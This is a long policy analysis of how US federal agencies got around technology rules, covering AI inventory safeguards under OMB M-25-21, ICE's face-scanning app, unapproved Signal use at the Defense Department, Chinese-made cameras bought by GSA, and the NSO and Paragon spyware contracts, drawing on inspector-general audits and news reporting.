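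Agencies used the definition far more often, listing 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Most high-impact systems inform a human who then decides, so it is hard to say whether the AI was the principal basis. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

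Most uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety kept a high-impact label after the wording changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the flagged uses among them, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some downgrades are easy to defend. In April 2026 the Energy Department removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot assistants, and office software of that kind is rarely used to make decisions about people's rights. Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) downgrade of a mobile identity tool for travellers is harder to defend. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP gave no reason and erased the safeguard information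 it had already published.

Counts of missing safeguards can overstate how often agencies broke the rules. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, found a completed impact assessment for only 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and an established appeal process for only 16. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required those answers only for fully deployed systems, so many of the blanks may be for systems that didn't have to answer. Brookings counted only deployed systems and still found that more than 85% of them lacked some required information. Agencies had filed most of these entries before the April deadline, so the gaps did not yet prove a breach.

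Some agencies did catch up. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory in July, three months late. ICE, part of DHS, reclassified its licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The change may have exempted the tool from the safeguards, and ICE deleted its entries about those safeguards.

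Even a full inventory contains only what an agency reports about itself. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. ICE had been using its translation tool for immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed. OMB's guidance forbids agencies to withhold entries to hide embarrassment or violations of law, but outsiders can't easily check an unpublished entry. Documents also can't show whether agents on the street follow their training or whether anyone reads the appeals.

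### Mobile Fortify

ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, is an example of an agency deploying a tool well before finishing the paperwork. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document with a phone, and CBP's systems search government records for possible matches. Those systems draw on databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

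The app went into use on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. By January 2026, when DHS published its *AI Use Case Inventory*, agents had been scanning faces for eight months. The inventory classed the app as high-impact and deployed, but testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback were all still in progress. According to the entry, ICE would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.

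It is debatable whether ICE was breaking the rule in those months. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, and on a plain reading ICE ignored this. But the memo also gave agencies a year to document that they had implemented the safeguards, and ICE could argue that the year covered new tools as well as old ones. After 3 April 2026 ICE could no longer argue this. It needed completed safeguards, a waiver or a genuine pilot, or it had to stop using the app. DHS did not publish an updated inventory until July, so for three months the public could not tell from the inventory which of these applied. In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a DHS document that set out plans to give local police facial recognition technology used by immigration agents. Some cities forbid their own police to use such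 technology.

Privacy law has a similar requirement. EPIC and other groups complained in a letter (EPIC, 2025) that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, although one was required according to an internal screening document.

Splitting the app between two agencies made responsibility harder to trace. In its inventory entry, ICE says it did not train, test or evaluate the matching models and refers readers to CBP, which runs them. But M-25-21 still requires an agency without access to a model's code or data to test it another way, for example by submitting queries and checking the results. ICE could have photographed volunteers whose identities it knew and counted the errors.

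Mobile Fortify is only modest evidence of capability pressure. DHS says the app helps agents who would otherwise search several separate systems, which is a plausible advantage, but the inventory entry doesn't measure the app against the older method. More importantly, M-25-21 did not ban the app. ICE could have used the same tool lawfully after completing the assessments, as long as nothing disqualifying turned up. By going ahead early, ICE gained time and perhaps avoided the risk of an unwelcome finding.

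### Whether waivers weaken a rule

Critics of waivers argue that if officials can lift a safeguard whenever it seriously impedes their work, it stops applying just when someone has a strong reason to ignore it. They add that the official who grants the waiver may want the tool too, and that annual renewal can make an emergency measure permanent. The 2024 extensions support this worry, since agencies could easily put off the requirements and did so for about nine in ten of the uses in the early count.

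The usual defense of waivers is that an agency with an urgent need will break a rule that has none, and will keep quiet about it. A waiver at least records a date, a reason and an official who can be held responsible. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that waivers could show how well agencies were managing AI's risks. Banning waivers could keep that information from the public without preventing any use of AI.

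The two inventories give this reply some support. In 2024 the public learned that agencies had postponed the safeguards for 206 uses. In 2026, when no individual extensions were available, agencies disclosed hardly any waivers, but some missed the deadline and others relabeled a system or moved it back to a pilot. The comparison is rough, because the administration, the definition of risky AI and the size of the workforce had all changed, and two government shutdowns had disrupted DHS. Still, it suggests that a demanding waiver process brings departures into the open only if the other ways around the rules are at least as demanding. An official who can declare a system low-risk in a sentence has little reason to apply for a waiver and defend it every year.

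Agencies may also want relief from AI rules for reasons unrelated to a tool's quality. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left too few staff and too little contract support. He would let AI agents run without a person in the loop only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework and continuous monitoring, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans involved.

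Rojas was not admitting to a breach, because M-25-21 requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, and his department reported just four such uses out of 162. But the memorandum does not make clear whether a shortage of reviewers for those four would count as an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". If the chief AI officer decided that it did and granted a waiver, the department would have to tell OMB and publish a summary of its reasons. If nobody asked for a waiver, the reviews might stop, and the inventory could still list human oversight as established.

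## Unapproved encrypted messaging and banned cameras: what auditors found

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside it, and can check what the agency says about itself against emails, contracts and sworn interviews. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives these officials access to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. The inspector general of the Defense Department (DoD) can also subpoena witnesses, but not serving federal employees. Those employees usually cooperate because their superiors can discipline them for refusing, but that gives the inspector general little leverage when the person under investigation runs the department.

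Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them, and they don't publish everything they find. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and manages property for the government. Its deputy inspector general told a House subcommittee about three recent audits (Erickson, 2024). His office had kept one of them, on the security of GSA's mobile devices, from the public.

### Signal at the Defense Department

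On 15 March 2025, about two hours before the United States began striking Houthi forces in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the launch and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a free, end-to-end encrypted app. The chat's 19 members included a journalist whom the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added by mistake. With limited exceptions, DoD Instruction 8170.01 forbids staff to send nonpublic information through messaging services that the department does not control.

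The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) interviewed ten current and former officials under oath and concluded that Hegseth had broken this rule. Some of the details he sent matched an email that Central Command, which ran the operation, had classified as secret. The auditors accepted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information, but Signal was still not approved for sending it. They also found that he and his office had failed to preserve the messages, which the law required them to copy to an official account within 20 days.

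Hegseth was in a secure room at his home, with several classified ways to reach the other officials in the chat and an aide whose job was to connect him. In a written statement, he said that he wanted to give colleagues a "heads up" before they notified allies and spoke to the media, and that the full details had gone through official channels. If so, Signal offered him little that the approved systems did not, except that his colleagues were already using it, so convenience explains his choice better than capability does.

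The DoD inspector general's report explains less about why the chat was on Signal. Waltz, then a White House official, set it up, and the inspector general has no jurisdiction over the White House. Hegseth declined to be interviewed or to hand over his phone, and Signal had automatically deleted the strike messages before his staff took screenshots on 27 March. White House lawyers had sent DoD a fuller copy, but the department would not share it with the auditors because DoD had not created it. The auditors relied partly on a transcript in *The Atlantic*, the magazine of the journalist who had been added to the chat. One official told them that Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in a second Signal group that included people from outside the department, but they couldn't check this without his phone.

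A DoD lawyer replied that someone else had set the messages to disappear after a week, that Hegseth had been travelling, and that his office had saved what was left within the 20 days. The lawyer supplied no supporting documents, so the auditors left these points out of their findings. The explanation suggests carelessness about records more than an attempt to hide them, although the deleted messages are missing from the record either way.

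The auditors made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal because they considered it one instance of a department-wide problem. The DoD Office of Inspector General's companion report, *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviews seven earlier reports on unapproved messaging. Five of them give quite different reasons for the practice.

| Who, and year of the report | What they used | Reason |
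|---|---|---|
| Staff working from home early in the pandemic (2021) | Unapproved video apps and their own laptops and phones | Their offices had not prepared for mass telework |
| The head of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team (2021) | Signal | Four of 11 subordinates described a perception that the aim was to avoid records and disclosure rules |
| Regional commands working with foreign partners (2022) | Services outside DoD's control (the published version blacks out the main finding) | Approved tools did not meet all their needs, and partners had trouble using them |
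| Users of DoD phones (2023) | Unapproved messaging apps | DoD had no comprehensive policy on apps and gave too little training |
| Air Force staff in Romania moving military aid to Ukraine (2024) | Personal devices and unapproved apps | Commanders had not supplied approved equipment or clear guidance on what was classified |

The Romanian case is the best evidence of capability pressure, since the staff had no adequate permitted substitute. The inspector general recommended giving them the equipment and has since closed that recommendation. The regional commands had a similar problem, and DoD's chief information officer conceded in 2025 that the department's tools still did not fully meet the commands' need to share unclassified messages with coalition partners. The auditors partly blame the lack of a good approved tool. Their first recommendation was that DoD provide one that works on mobile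 devices and with foreign partners, keeps records and has "a user-friendly interface".

No approved tool could satisfy someone who uses Signal to avoid leaving records. That may have been a motive at the Defense Digital Service, though the subordinates were describing their perception, not necessarily something they had seen. According to Military Times (2021), investigators who suspected a toxic workplace discovered the use of Signal by accident while looking into 30 hotline complaints. They could not substantiate any mistreatment of staff.

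DoD's rule allows an exception for emergencies and other critical needs when official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, which might have applied to the team in Romania. But the instruction appears to let the head of a military service or agency approve outside services, while a 2023 memorandum reserves the final decision for the department's chief information security officer. DoD revised the instruction in March 2025 without resolving the conflict, and the chief information officer has admitted that people are confused. Waivers are harder to get if staff must first work out who can grant them.

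The inspector general expected better training for senior officials to solve much of the problem. But the department's intelligence and security office concluded that the problem was compliance, not awareness, citing an earlier survey in which 96% of the DoD organisations that responded said their leaders and staff knew the risks of using outside apps. The organisations were assessing themselves, so the figure may be too high. Even so, Hegseth did not claim in his statement that he didn't know the rule, and training would not have given the Romanian team the equipment it needed.

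Nobody knows how common unapproved messaging is. The inspector general asked the intelligence and security office to find out. The office agreed that use was probably widespread but refused to measure it. It argued that a survey would not produce useful answers, a problem that also affects research on unapproved chatbot use. Finding Signal on a work phone would prove little, because DoD lets staff install such apps for personal use. The office offered instead to ask leaders, probably in 2027, whether they knew of any unapproved use, while telling them not to ask their staff. The inspector general rejected this as too slow and too vague. In September 2025, 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven earlier reports were still open.

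### Mixed advice on encryption

The auditors found that some staff had used outside messaging services because they seemed secure, although DoD's instruction bans such services even when they appear secure. Those staff could cite official advice. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into US phone companies. That December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, such as Signal. The advice did not override DoD's rule or make Signal suitable for military plans, but an official who read it three months before the Yemen strikes could reasonably have concluded that the government trusted the app.

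For years, other parts of the government had treated strong encryption as an obstacle. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. In 2019 Attorney General William Barr asked Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services without giving investigators a way to read messages. The FBI wanted to read suspects' messages and CISA wanted to protect officials' messages. These goals are compatible in principle but hard to combine in one product, because a foreign intelligence service may find the access built for the police. Salt Typhoon reportedly reached systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

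Records law creates a similar problem. TeleMessage, which sold modified versions of popular messaging apps, had a version of Signal that archived every message. A photographer captured Waltz using it at a cabinet meeting in April 2025. Days later, 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into the company's systems and taken some customers' messages and data about CBP staff. The hacker did not obtain Waltz's messages. Archiving was the weakness because it gave the company's servers readable copies of messages, which ordinary Signal would not have done.

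Signal was the better tool for private conversation, but it lacked the record-keeping that official business requires, and the product that added it lost much of the security. Because an approved app has to both keep out eavesdroppers and preserve a record, comparing it with Signal only on encryption and ease of use exaggerates the capability gap.

### Chinese-made conference cameras

Auditors at GSA, unlike those at DoD, could compare the restricted product with permitted ones the agency had already tried. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 generally limits larger federal purchases to goods from the United States and designated countries, which do not include China. The Act is meant to promote open trade, whereas the ban on Chinese drones is about security.

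The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Purchased Chinese-Manufactured Videoconference Cameras and Justified It Using Misleading Market Research* (2024) examined the purchase of 70 cameras in March 2022 and 80 more that October, after a GSA employee raised concerns. The auditors read the purchase files, interviewed the people involved and did their own market research. They did not name the manufacturer, but Federal News Network's *GSA CIO, IG spar over purchase of China-made video conferencing cameras* identified it as Owl Labs.

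Before approving the first purchase, the contracting officer asked GSA's technology staff why only this camera would do. They replied that no compliant product met their needs, although they had already evaluated one that did. By the second purchase, three suitable compliant cameras were on sale, and the staff had evaluated two of them. They also wrongly stated that one compliant model had to be permanently mounted. In a table comparing the products with GSA's requirements, they filled in entries only for the camera they wanted. The contracting officer told the auditors that accurate research would have required her to consider only compliant cameras.

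The staff said users preferred the Owl Labs camera because it could sit in the middle of a table, while the compliant ones had to go at the end of the room. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, later defended the camera, citing its 360-degree view, portability and low price, according to Federal News Network. The compliant cameras may have been less capable, since a camera in the middle of a table can probably show a meeting better than one at the end of the room. But the difference was small, convenience and price also played a part, and the staff never listed the camera's position as a requirement. If it mattered that much, they could have listed it and asked the senior official in charge of contracting to rule that no compliant product would do, but GSA never obtained that ruling.

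The auditors wrote that the staff had misled the contracting officer. Erickson told Congress that his office had found no evidence of intentional deception, MeriTalk reported, though he also said that GSA's argument for the purchase "does not pass the commonsense test". Auditors can often prove from a file that a statement was false, but they can rarely prove that its author knew. The staff had evaluated the compliant cameras themselves, so it is hard to believe that they didn't know about them. Carelessness better explains Shive's part. He trusted his team and signed a memorandum supporting each purchase without reading the market research.

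GSA made the second purchase two months after the audit began, when the staff involved knew that auditors were examining the first. In the model based on Becker's work, the probability of discovery was then close to 1, so the agency should have stopped unless it expected almost no punishment. It may also have believed it was in the right. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA officials have ‘fundamental disagreements’ with OIG* (2024) reported that GSA officials disputed that the purchase had broken trade law, though they admitted errors and generally agreed with the recommendations.

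The cameras were also a security risk. In June 2022, a security company disclosed five flaws in them and warned that an attacker could use a camera to get into its owner's network. GSA restricted the cameras' access to its own network as a precaution, but this also prevented them from updating automatically. In October 2022, 54 of the 152 cameras registered to GSA email addresses lacked the software that fixed the flaws. In September 2023, 29 of 210 still lacked it. GSA's administrator was confident in the agency's security measures and only partly agreed to get rid of the cameras.

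Staff had bought 82 of those 152 cameras separately with government purchase cards, and these had nothing to do with the purchases under investigation. The auditors sent questions about ten of the 82, which they had picked by judgement and not at random, so the answers can't show why the rest of the buyers chose the same camera. Some may have compared products carefully, and others may never have checked where the camera was made.

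### Phone location data

Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the data. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used such data without following DHS's privacy policies. Those policies and the E-Government Act of 2002 required agencies to have an approved privacy impact assessment before buying this kind of technology.

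As with ICE's face-scanning app, skipping the assessment saved the agencies time but gave them no extra capability. The assessment might have helped them anticipate misuse. One CBP employee used the data to track coworkers for no investigative purpose, according to FedScoop.

The agencies may still have wanted the data because it let them do things they otherwise couldn't. Since 2018 the Supreme Court has generally required investigators to get a warrant before they obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant to buy similar data on the open market, and the purchased data also lets them look for phones without having a suspect. 404 Media reported that ICE rejected a recommendation to stop using the data until it had an approved assessment, arguing that the data could produce leads that would otherwise stay hidden. ICE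 had an interest in making that argument, because it wanted to keep the product.

ICE later stopped buying the data, FedScoop reported. The audit may have contributed, though an agency can also drop a product because it costs too much or another supplier has replaced it. An audit of purchases can miss location data that is included in another product. In September 2025, two years after the audit, 404 Media reported that ICE was buying a surveillance tool that included location data from hundreds of millions of phones.

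## Spyware bought after a blacklisting: what leaked contracts show

The inspectors general could open purchase files and interview staff under oath. Outsiders studying government spyware have mostly had to rely on leaked contracts, procurement database notices and the papers the New York Times obtained by suing the FBI. These documents are good evidence of who bought what and when, but most provide little reliable evidence of the buyers' reasons.

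### The Landmark contract

On 3 November 2021 the Biden administration announced that it was blacklisting NSO Group, whose products foreign governments had used against journalists, activists and officials. Earlier that year the administration had learned that someone had hacked American diplomats based in Uganda with Pegasus, NSO's best-known product, which copies the contents of a phone and can turn on its camera and microphone. Five days after the announcement, the NSO affiliate Gideon Cyber Systems made a deal with "Cleopatra Holdings" for another NSO product, Landmark, which finds a phone's location from its number.

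Cleopatra Holdings was a cover name for Riva Networks, a small New Jersey contractor, according to the New York Times report that revealed the deal, which also ran in Deccan Herald as *A front company and a fake identity*. "Bill Malone" signed as chief executive of Cleopatra, but two people told the reporters he was really Robin Gamble, the head of Riva. Landmark users typed a phone number into an NSO website to see the phone's current location. Customers paid for a set number of searches a month. The contract named the "United States government" as the final user and allowed it to test the tool and use it on targets in Mexico.

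The contract is strong evidence that a government contractor bought access to Landmark, but it does not name an agency or show whether anyone used the tool. The claim of thousands of searches in Mexico comes from two unnamed people. The White House's claim of ignorance is plausible, because few officials there would have recognised either company's name.

The deal may not have broken any export rule either. Gideon was based in the United States, and NSO's owner at the time, a private equity firm, had set it up in 2020 to take over NSO's tools and staff and sell them to an American buyer. The Commerce Department's Entity List does not include US persons, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and a listing does not automatically cover a company's separate affiliates. An affiliate can still break the rules by acting as a front for a forbidden transaction. The contract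 defied the White House's policy but did not clearly break a law.

The contract also doesn't state why Riva chose Landmark. Several companies sell services that locate phones by tricking phone networks, and Senator Ron Wyden (2024) named two American ones in a letter to President Biden. If either company's service would have worked in Mexico, the capability gap between Landmark and a permitted substitute may have been small.

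### Whether the FBI knew

The FBI says Riva started using Landmark in 2021 without telling the bureau, and did not disclose it when a contract came up for renewal that November. The FBI also says it had told Riva and other contractors that year not to use NSO's products, according to AppleInsider's *Embarrassingly, a FBI investigation discovered that the FBI was using blacklisted iPhone*.

That instruction matters because the blacklisting itself did not stop the FBI from buying anything. If the FBI gave the instruction, the contractor broke the FBI's own restriction. If FBI staff knew about Landmark anyway, they were using a third party to get around their own rule.

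Some of the evidence supports the FBI's claim that it didn't know what the tool was. The admission was embarrassing, and the FBI's director ended the contract soon after the bureau found out. An agent who receives the location of a fugitive's phone can't tell which software found it. The FBI had also decided in July 2021 not to use NSO's products, so secretly buying another one would have been an odd reversal.

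Other evidence counts against the FBI's account. The FBI had already bought Pegasus through Riva, so it had good reason to ask what Riva was using. *FBI's purchase of mysterious spy tool for secret investigation sparks probe* reports that, according to two people with direct knowledge of the contract, the targeting of Mexican numbers continued into 2023, much longer than the FBI says. The FBI was also investigating itself, and Riva has not answered reporters' questions.

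The disagreement about dates doesn't necessarily mean anyone lied. According to Techdirt's *FBI Investigation Into Mysterious NSO Spyware Purchase Reveals It Was The FBI*, Riva also had contracts with the Defense Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration, so another agency might have wanted the later searches.

Most likely, nobody at the FBI asked which tool Riva was using. That would make Landmark a case of negligence, like most of those Grabosky studied, rather than a decision to break a rule to get a better tool. But this is only a guess, because the evidence about what FBI staff knew comes from anonymous officials and from an agency defending itself. The timing is also less damning if Riva was already using Landmark before the blacklisting. The November deal would then have continued an existing arrangement, and the expense and effort of switching could explain it as well as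 the tool's capability could.

### Pegasus at the FBI

The evidence of what the FBI wanted from Pegasus is better, because the newspaper obtained internal documents through its lawsuit. In 2018 an FBI official wrote to Israel's defence ministry that the bureau wanted to collect data from phones to prevent and investigate crime and terrorism. The FBI bought a licence in 2019, installed the system at a Riva site in New Jersey that June, and paid NSO about $5 million.

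The Times of Israel's *FBI came close to deploying NSO's spyware* reports that officials prepared a presentation in autumn 2020 on the risks and advantages of using Pegasus. In March 2021 the FBI's criminal investigators recommended in a memo that the bureau use it "under certain specific conditions". The FBI blacked out those conditions before releasing the memo. Officials also drafted guidelines for prosecutors on disclosing the use of hacking tools in criminal cases. On 22 July 2021, the FBI decided to stop all work towards using Pegasus.

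The FBI's public explanation left most of this out. When it confirmed the purchase in early 2022, it suggested that it had wanted to "stay abreast of emerging technologies and tradecraft", according to Associated Press' *FBI confirms it bought spyware from Israel's NSO Group* (2022). Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, had told senators in a closed session that the purpose was to work out how criminals could use it, "for example". A spokesperson later defended this as accurate because the FBI had never used Pegasus in an investigation. That may be literally true, but Wray didn't mention the FBI's plans to use it in investigations, which is a reason to be cautious about the FBI's account of Landmark.

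The FBI's experience with Pegasus also suggests that agencies don't always use the best tool available. When the FBI bought its licence, NSO had a near-monopoly on the best phone-hacking tools, so Pegasus was probably much more capable than the alternatives. Neither the blacklisting nor the executive order existed yet, but the FBI still chose not to use it.

The FBI's reasons for the decision are uncertain. The Times of Israel links it to bad publicity and evidence of human rights abuses, while Techdirt attributes it to constitutional problems with hacking Americans' phones. *Wyden Calls for Transparency on Government Hacking of Americans' Devices* (2022), from Ron Wyden's office, reports that the FBI was still refusing to explain in December 2022. In a court filing that year, the FBI's lawyers wrote that it might still "test, evaluate and potentially deploy other similar tools" to read criminals'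 encrypted messages.

In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris negotiated to buy NSO's hacking tools. Four people told the New York Times that officials at several US agencies had cautiously supported the idea. The White House objected publicly and the deal collapsed. If it had gone through, agencies could have bought the same technology from an American company that was not on the blacklist.

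### What the 2023 order changed

Biden signed Executive Order 14093 less than a week before the Landmark contract became public. The order leaves agencies to judge whether a spyware product is too risky. The table compares the order's main grounds for that judgment with what outsiders know about NSO and about Paragon, the company whose spyware ICE agreed to buy in 2024.

| Ground for finding a product too risky | NSO | Paragon |
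|---|---|---|
| A foreign government or person has used it to hack US government devices | Yes, the diplomats in Uganda | No public evidence |
| A foreign intelligence service that spies on the United States controls the vendor | US spy agencies worried about Israeli back doors, but nobody has publicly shown any | Americans have owned it since before ICE revived its contract |
| Foreign governments have used the vendor's spyware to intimidate critics or suppress dissent | Yes, in several countries | Researchers found it on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy |
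| The vendor supplies governments that systematically repress their opponents | Yes, for example Saudi Arabia | Unclear |

A record of misuse does not automatically rule a product out. Officials must also consider whether the vendor knew about the misuse and what it did in response, such as cancelling the customer's contract. This gives vendors a reason to drop abusive customers, but it also gives an agency that wants the product an argument for buying it.

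Under the order, an agency that wants to buy spyware must first read a classified assessment of spyware, which the Director of National Intelligence updates twice a year, and consider whether the vendor has controls against misuse. If the agency later learns of new risks, it must reconsider. Its reports go to the White House and the intelligence director, so the public may never learn what it decided.

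Besides the waiver, the order has an exception for testing, research, cybersecurity and developing defences. An agency that buys spyware for these purposes must notify the president's national security adviser within 45 days, but it doesn't need a certificate that the product is safe. The exception would have covered the FBI's tests of Pegasus, but not its plan to use the spyware in criminal cases. A leaked licence might not show which of these uses an agency had in mind.

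The order covers only remote access to a computer, so it is unclear whether it would have applied to Landmark. A senior administration official told the New York Times that the contract would violate the order, while the FBI said the tool had not given it access to "an actual device, phone or computer". A lawyer could argue that the phone company's server counts as the computer. But in his 2024 letter Wyden asked Biden to extend the order to services that track phones through the network, which suggests he thought it did not already cover them.

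The order's ban on using a third party applies only to spyware that the agency has found too risky. An agency that never asks which tool its contractor uses, as may have happened with Landmark, will never make that finding, so the ban may not apply to it.

### ICE's contract with Paragon

On 27 September 2024, ICE's investigations branch signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American arm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. Paragon makes Graphite, which can break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. ICE paused the work on 8 October while the White House reviewed whether the contract complied with the order.

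The order had stopped a purchase within two weeks, which is better evidence that it worked than its wording alone. But according to the Daily Herald, the halt came after public reporting on the contract. Agencies are supposed to vet spyware themselves before buying it, so without the publicity, the White House might not have checked how well ICE had done this.

The case against Paragon grew stronger during the halt. In 2025 WhatsApp found that someone had targeted more than 90 of its users with Paragon's spyware. Italian officials accepted responsibility for some of the hacking in their country, and Paragon said it had stopped working with Italian agencies. An American private equity firm bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice.

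On 30 August 2025 ICE lifted the stop-work order. The independent journalist Jack Poulson found the change in a procurement notice, but the passage he quoted did not give a reason. The government had dropped only the hold on this contract, not the executive order itself, though the headline of Bloomberg Government's *ICE to Gain Access to Spyware After Biden Order Dropped* (2025) could be read to mean that the order had been repealed. The digital-rights group Access Now pointed out that reviving the contract did not necessarily mean anyone had finished the review.

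ICE closed out the contract in January 2026. That April, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress about unnamed spyware, which may therefore not be Paragon's. The Department of Homeland Security later told NPR that it had not "entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc.", according to Michigan Public. This does not rule out a contract with REDLattice or a reseller, although NPR searched for one with REDLattice and found nothing. It is not publicly known whether ICE ever used Graphite.

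On this evidence, officials seem more likely to have approved the use of Paragon's spyware than to have gone around the order, but the approval is unproven. Paragon had broken with its Italian customers and had a new American owner, both of which would have helped ICE argue that the risks were acceptable. If officials lifted the hold without finishing the assessment, and ICE then used Graphite, ICE broke the order. To rule this out, the government would have to show the signed certificate and the notice to the national security adviser, with their dates.

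Lyons justified the spyware by writing that terrorist organisations were exploiting encrypted messaging and that ICE needed "cutting-edge technological tools" in response. There is no similar claim from a named official for Landmark. But ICE was defending a controversial purchase, and the published parts of his letter do not compare the spyware with other ways of getting the same messages, such as seizing a suspect's phone with a warrant.

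Politics explains the timing at least as well. ICE wanted the product in September 2024 and still wanted it in August 2025, but by then there was a new administration, which had the power to block the purchase. Because the spyware company had also changed owners, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of politics. Still, the Trump administration has been more lenient towards spyware companies in other cases. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the maker of Predator, a rival product.

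NSO also hopes to benefit. It has appointed David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, chairman and has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020. In May 2026 it was still on the blacklist, but it had told a court that an American agency's use of Pegasus was "reasonably foreseeable".

Congress was still asking basic questions that summer. In July, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded that ICE explain why it had bought spyware (CBS News, *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*, 2026). In August, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked GAO to review hacking by federal law enforcement agencies. The agencies publish no yearly figures on their hacking, according to a letter from Wyden's office (2026). The two lawmakers asked how agencies acquire and secure their hacking tools,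 whether staff misuse them and what judges are told. They did not specifically ask whether ICE had followed the spyware order or whether a less intrusive tool would have worked.

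## Cloud services approved after they had spread: what review files show

GCC High is a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data that includes email and the Teams meeting software. The Justice Department used it openly for almost five years before the government's security reviewers approved it, whereas Riva bought NSO's tool under a cover name. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, read the reviewers' memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Unlike the spyware contracts, the reviewers' files record why officials decided as they did.

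### How FedRAMP works

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of GSA, reviews the security of cloud services for the whole US government. OMB created it in 2011 to "safely accelerate" agencies' move to the cloud (Young, 2024, *FedRAMP Policy Memo*). Safety and speed can conflict, because a thorough review is slow. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* tells suppliers that cloud services holding federal data must have FedRAMP authorisation.

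The supplier first hires an accredited outside firm to assess the product. An interested agency can then review the product against FedRAMP's standards and approve it for its own use, and FedRAMP checks the file last. FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies took this "agency path" instead of waiting for FedRAMP to review the product first.

While FedRAMP was reviewing the product, agencies could already deploy it, and a public government website listed it as "in process". A service could therefore hold federal data for years without the required authorisation. The programme itself permitted this early use, whereas approval after the fact usually follows unlawful use.

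### The GCC High review

Some Justice Department officials were nervous about who might see court and police records in the cloud. IT specialists there recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet the department's stricter security needs. Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department.

The file reached FedRAMP that April, at a bad time for Microsoft. GAO had recently found that some agencies' reviews were poor, and FedRAMP had authorised many of the products anyway. A former reviewer told ProPublica that the team had started to review new files more closely.

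The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, the team could not tell whether a hacker who intercepted the data could read it. Microsoft objected that drawing one for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption happened. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams were never as detailed as they wanted, and the work never moved on from email to other services.

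John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for Microsoft, said something was always missing from the drawings because there was no standard for them. That complaint is fair about the first attempt but weaker after the template. The reviewers also said that Amazon and Google routinely provided the same detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code. If so, Microsoft may have been unable rather than unwilling to produce the diagrams, which would be about as worrying.

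The outside assessors might have caught the problem, but Microsoft was paying them. A former reviewer said that both firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. The claim rests on one anonymous source, and Kratos has a reputation to protect. But FedRAMP did put Kratos on a corrective plan, which shows that reviewers were dissatisfied at the time.

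In summer 2023, Chinese hackers stole emails belonging to the commerce secretary and other senior officials from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorised. A White House security official called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, who concluded that he had support for standing firm. That October, Conrad ended the talks over GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but he wrote that they "still lack visibility into the security gaps". Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted authorisation.

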